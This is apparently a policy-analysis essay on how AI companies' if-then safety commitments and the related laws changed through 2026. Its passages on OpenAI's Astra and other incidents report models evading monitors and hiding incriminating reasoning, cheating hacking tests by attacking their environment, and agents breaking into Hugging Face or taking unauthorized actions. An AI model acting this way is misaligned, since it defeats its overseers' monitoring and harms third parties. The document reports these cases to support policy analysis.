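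The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists Anthropic's public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress and tries not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. By early April it had met two goals by launching its ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, and the company replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

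### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky gave his reasons in a post on the day of the release, speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic. The old policy would have required the company to pause or slow down if it lacked adequate protections for a model that it decided had crossed a high threshold, either substantial help to a state's weapons program or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Because Anthropic assessed its own models, it had a strong motive to find that they had not crossed either threshold. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach that conclusion, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

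Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the lower threshold for automated research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. The removal fits Karnofsky's account, in which the policy was distorting the company's judgment. It also fits a less flattering account, in which the company dropped a demanding threshold as it came close to reaching it.

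He also argued that some targets were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the weights from the most capable states by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. In his view, a goal that looked impossible did not motivate anyone. Staff could try long shots, or improve security gradually and hope for more time. By contrast, making models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons had been hard but possible. The old policy had helped many teams cooperate on that work, and he doubted Anthropic would have achieved as much without a similar policy.

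The ASL-3 security standard was somewhere in between. Some employees thought it required Anthropic to stop even sophisticated insiders with authorized access from stealing the weights, while others thought it required less. In May 2025 Anthropic chose the weaker reading by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thought the stricter reading had been unrealistic in the time available. Still, outsiders have little reason to rely on a target that a company can change shortly before it has to meet it.

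### The grey zone

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections that same month because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called this the "grey zone" and expected companies to stay in it for a long time. In 2023 he and METR had imagined a recognizable point after which a company could say that its work was unsafe and call for government action. He now thought that a company pausing in the grey zone would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

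His evidence included a well-resourced randomized trial with results still to come. He did not name it, but he probably meant the one by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), though their paper is dated six days before his post, so he may have had another in mind. Their trial closely resembles the safer laboratory experiment in his 2024 essay. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of molecular biology tasks. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

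In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group. That is about four people compared with five, far too few to show a difference in either direction. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

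Results from written tests are more worrying. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In another experiment, novices with access to AI models beat experts on several sets of biology questions. The laboratory trial is better evidence of how well novices can do hands-on work, but it tested models from mid-2025, and companies had released stronger ones before the results appeared.

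The grey zone is therefore real, but it is a better argument against promising to pause than against if-then commitments in general. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without proof of danger because it could no longer rule the danger out, much as Karnofsky's essay had recommended, and because the protections were manageable. Acting on such uncertain evidence is harder when the commitment requires a long halt.

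Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Karnofsky replies that the old thresholds would not have set off an alarm either, at least in the politics of 2026.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Habryka called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. His best public evidence is an exchange in the comments on Karnofsky's 2023 post. A commenter complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the commenter could not have read the policy. Hubinger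 later maintained that he had only been describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

Habryka considered Anthropic's old policy unworkable and did not want the company to keep it, but he wanted it to answer for having made the promise. He exempted Karnofsky, whose comments on the subject had seemed consistent to him over the years. Another reader disagreed and cited the Carnegie essay.

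Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally, and he wished the first policy had not created that impression. But he denied having changed his own position. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses.

The Carnegie Endowment essay supports each side on a different point. Its definition of if-then commitments includes the promise that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", with no exception for competition. Its main text also describes Anthropic's policy as a commitment to pause as needed. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would stop. Much later, Karnofsky writes that early voluntary commitments "can contain" escape clauses, and he looks to regulation for lasting restraint.

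Karnofsky therefore expected the commitments to reduce risk in much the same way in both years, mainly by leading to regulation, but the commitment itself changed. In the essay, a company stops unless a careless competitor is close to overtaking it, and even that exception is optional. Under version 3.0, Anthropic continues unless it has a clear lead or knows that its competitors are being careful. The essay's loose escape clause might also have allowed Anthropic to continue in 2026, but the company would first have had to invoke it.

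Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until that moment, but decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans and because he expected the public to react little when Anthropic used the clause. Other companies would then learn that they could drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. They could draw the same lesson from version 3.0, although Anthropic explained its reasons before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

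Mowshowitz gave the company credit for that but still thought it had broken promises that people had relied on. The previous version had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. He argued that Anthropic was now willing to cross the thresholds first. He advised readers to treat the remaining "commitments" as statements of intent, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time even though it significantly hurt the company.

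Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. After studying it more closely, they became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new information about internal models and the company's reasons for proceeding, though Anthropic would still largely be "grading its own homework". They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. Anthropic now argued that only collective action could keep the risks low. If so, they thought, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation.

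## How the pledges and the essay's forecast have held up

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy Anthropic's weaker commitments, but many of the Seoul signatories had made few commitments in the first place. In December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, METR counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Ten of the original sixteen had published one, as had Nvidia and Magic, which joined later.

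Six signatories had not published a framework: all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai), Mistral AI (the only signatory based in the European Union), Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. METR lists the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately because IBM had only summarized its existing practices and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices.

A published framework doesn't necessarily contain an if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. By its count, only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies without all three had not necessarily broken their pledges, since the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on risk. Two months after METR's count,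 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

### How much the frameworks promise

METR's counts show whether a framework has a given element, but not how strong it is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure strength in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026). They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company scored 0 percent on a criterion if its framework ignored it and 100 percent if its framework addressed it in an exemplary way.

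Anthropic came first with 34 percent, for the policy it had before version 3.0, and OpenAI second with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Amazon and Microsoft 18 each, Nvidia and xAI 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Highest score | Score from copying the best practices |
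|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Oversight within the company and from outside | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The low scores partly reflect the standard used, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. It is close to the one the 2023 critic used to judge responsible scaling policies, and no AI company has had decades to meet it, as nuclear operators have. The 54 percent figure is more informative because it includes only things that at least one company has already put in writing.

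Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and didn't make clear who would decide. Almost none described how they would look for dangers not already on their lists.

The study grades only companies' written frameworks, so a company can score well without following its framework, or badly despite being careful. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, for example, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

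xAI's record shows how far documents and conduct can diverge. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework promised to share such results. A draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August 2025, no longer included those thresholds.

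### From voluntary practice to law

Karnofsky expected company policies to spread first, then standards and audits, and then regulation from around September 2026. The policies did spread, from the three METR described in August 2024 to twelve at the end of 2025. In early 2026 the International AI Safety Report found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

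California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year earlier than in Karnofsky's example and before the standards and audits he expected to come first. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds and the protections, and has to halt only if its own framework requires it.

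SB 53 can therefore make an if-then commitment enforceable, but it doesn't require anyone to make one. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company may revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, much as the Seoul pledges allow. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. So a company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces.

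Karnofsky had suggested a law of this kind in December 2024, but he had hoped regulators would build on practices already shown to work. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for such checks.

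New York's RAISE Act follows the same model, and Illinois has adopted a similar approach. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the California and New York laws apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Some of the smaller Seoul signatories are therefore probably exempt.

The European Union goes further. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The rule on thresholds, as quoted by METR, requires a signatory to define measurable risk levels in terms of capabilities, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The Code also lists security measures, which companies may replace with others that achieve the same aims. If a signatory finds that a model's risks are unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced them. This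 is an if-then commitment that a regulator can enforce, although the company still makes the first judgment about what is acceptable. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, within weeks of Karnofsky's date.

Congress was much slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September 2026, two years after the essay, that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One would have required developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. An earlier draft of that bill, the Great American AI Act, would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal proposal so far but harmful on balance because it would block those state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

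By December three more ambitious proposals were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of companies | How it could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
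| EU Code of Practice | In use, but companies choose whether to sign | A framework with measurable thresholds, and security measures or their equivalent | The company may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |
| SB 53 (California) | Law | A published framework, which the company must follow | Only through the company's own framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
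| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Checks by independent organizations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block it |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Checks by independent organizations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the company | The government could block its release or issue an emergency order |

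The SAFE AI Act is the closest to Karnofsky's idea of a regulation with specific protections. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and it has one Republican sponsor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. It also reports that in November, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

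Outside audits, which Karnofsky placed in the middle stage of his timeline, are arriving after the first laws and partly because the government insisted on them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October 2026, gave leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic has also begun working with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with much the same access as employees.

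Karnofsky was therefore roughly right about when regulation would come, and the state laws build on the companies' frameworks. He was less accurate about what would persuade politicians. Bullock traces the change in Washington's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then the White House had mostly dismissed such risks and tried to block state laws.

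### When companies held back

Anthropic withheld that model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public but gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's written policy probably didn't require the restriction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect on 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. The company seems to have used its own judgment about a danger its policy did not list. Karnofsky had listed the discovery of software flaws as a candidate tripwire in 2024.

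OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattacks and applied it in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk even while it is developing such a model. The framework doesn't require a halt if the safeguards are good enough.

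According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. OpenAI took these steps before it was sure of the rating, which is how Karnofsky's safety buffer was supposed to work.

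By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the rating. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks but now considered the safeguards sufficient. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

OpenAI had some evidence for its decision. When testers used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

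Other results were less reassuring. One of the safeguards monitors the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the main tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. As written, its 2023 framework was stricter because it limited any release to medium risk.

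The written commitment clearly influenced what OpenAI did with Astra, but so did an accident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Although Astra was not involved, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August. Without the break-in, the Critical rating might have caused a shorter delay.

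Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. These pauses came after something had gone wrong, whereas if-then commitments are supposed to make a company stop beforehand.

### Anthropic's delay in November

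On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The delay could last longer if the work had not gone well enough by January.

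*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. He did not present the delay as required by the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it doesn't fit either of the situations in which version 3.0 promises one. Amodei did not claim strong evidence that competitors were being careful, or a clear lead, and he wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was apparently a judgment by the company's leaders.

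Outside pressure may have influenced Anthropic, though nobody outside the company can say how much. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Earlier in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On 19 November, when the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

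Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for the next stage of their training anyway. Another pointed out that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Those moves are better evidence than the delay, because they are harder to explain as part of a normal training schedule.

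In February, Karnofsky had argued that a company pausing on uncertain evidence would look alarmist. Investors, at least, did not punish Anthropic, whose shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. But he had been thinking of pauses that might last years, and six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice. It is also much shorter and less damaging than the pause that would make Mowshowitz admit he was wrong.

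In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws under which governments would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Such laws would make if-then commitments legally binding, much as Bengio and colleagues had proposed in 2023. Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.
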